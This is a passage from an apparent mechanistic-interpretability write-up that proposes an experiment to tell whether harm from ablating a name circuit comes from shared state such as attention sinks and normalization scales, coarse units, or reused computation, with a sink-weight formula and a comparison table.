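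A rise in accuracy is not enough evidence by itself, since Xu produced a similar rise by deleting mostly sink heads. But the adjustment also changed later heads in the specific ways expected from the name circuit, which general damage would be very unlikely to do.

Shared state and reuse can also be the same thing. In OLMoE, a model that chooses between alternative MLP blocks, Xu ablated eight heads that attend to the previous token. Accuracy fell by 57.6 points on sequences, 37.6 on the question of where someone lives, and 6.0 on years, but rose by 26 points on names. The heads may supply information about word order that several tasks use, which would be both a shared signal and a reused computation.

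### Restoring the shared variable

A specificity gap near zero fits all of these explanations, because each predicts that ablating one task's circuit will harm other tasks. To separate them, one could repeat the ablation while holding the shared quantities at their normal values. For the effect of the name circuit on addition, the steps would be:

1. Run the intact model on addition prompts and record the normalization scales, any spike coordinates at the first token, and each head's attention weight on that token.
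2. Ablate the name circuit and measure accuracy on addition.
3. Ablate it again with the recorded quantities restored, first one at a time and then together.
4. Do the same on name prompts, and repeat everything with random sets of the same size.

Restoring a sink requires some care. Fixing a head's whole attention pattern would hide components that work by redirecting attention, so it is better to fix only the sink's weight, *s*₁, and let the other tokens compete for the rest:

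*s*ⱼ = (1 − *s*₁) · exp(*a*ⱼ) / Σₖ≠₁ exp(*a*ₖ) for *j* ≠ 1

where the scores *a* come from the ablated run. If a head normally puts 0.8 of its weight on the sink, the content tokens then have 0.2 to divide between them, whatever the ablation does to the sink's score.

Suppose ablating the name circuit lowers the score by 70 points on names and 65 on addition. If restoring the shared quantities reduces these losses to 60 and 10, most of the harm to addition came from shared state, and the circuit is much more specific than it seemed. If both losses nearly vanish, the circuit supported both tasks mainly by maintaining that state. If neither loss changes much, coarse units or reuse is a more likely explanation.

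A second ablation can help separate those two. The researcher would ablate only the MLP neurons or features that matter for names, instead of whole MLP blocks.

| Source of the harm to addition | Restore the shared quantities | Ablate only the units that matter for names |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged shared state | Addition recovers | Addition suffers only if those units maintain the state |
| Blocks that hold many features | Little change | Addition mostly survives |
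| A computation that both tasks use | Little change | Addition still suffers |

A further test of reuse would be to replace a shared component's output on one task with its output on the other. If the component does the same job in both tasks, the replacement should change the answer predictably.

The recorded quantities can carry information about the answer. A head that detects repeated words puts less weight on the sink when a word repeats, so restoring that weight from the same prompt would pass information about the repetition to the ablated model. Using the average over other prompts of the same task reduces this leak. Before trusting the result, a researcher should insert these averages without ablating anything and check that accuracy stays the same. If accuracy falls, the model relies on the quantity varying from prompt to prompt, and holding it fixed would remove part of the computation.

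The test would work best when few components are ablated, since a frozen normalization scale becomes unnatural when most of the residual stream is missing. The 17 common components in Llama-3.2-3B are a good starting point, because ablating them one at a time would leave most of the model intact. Neither Li and Subramani nor Huang held any shared quantity fixed during their ablations, so their results show how far the harm spreads without identifying the mechanism.
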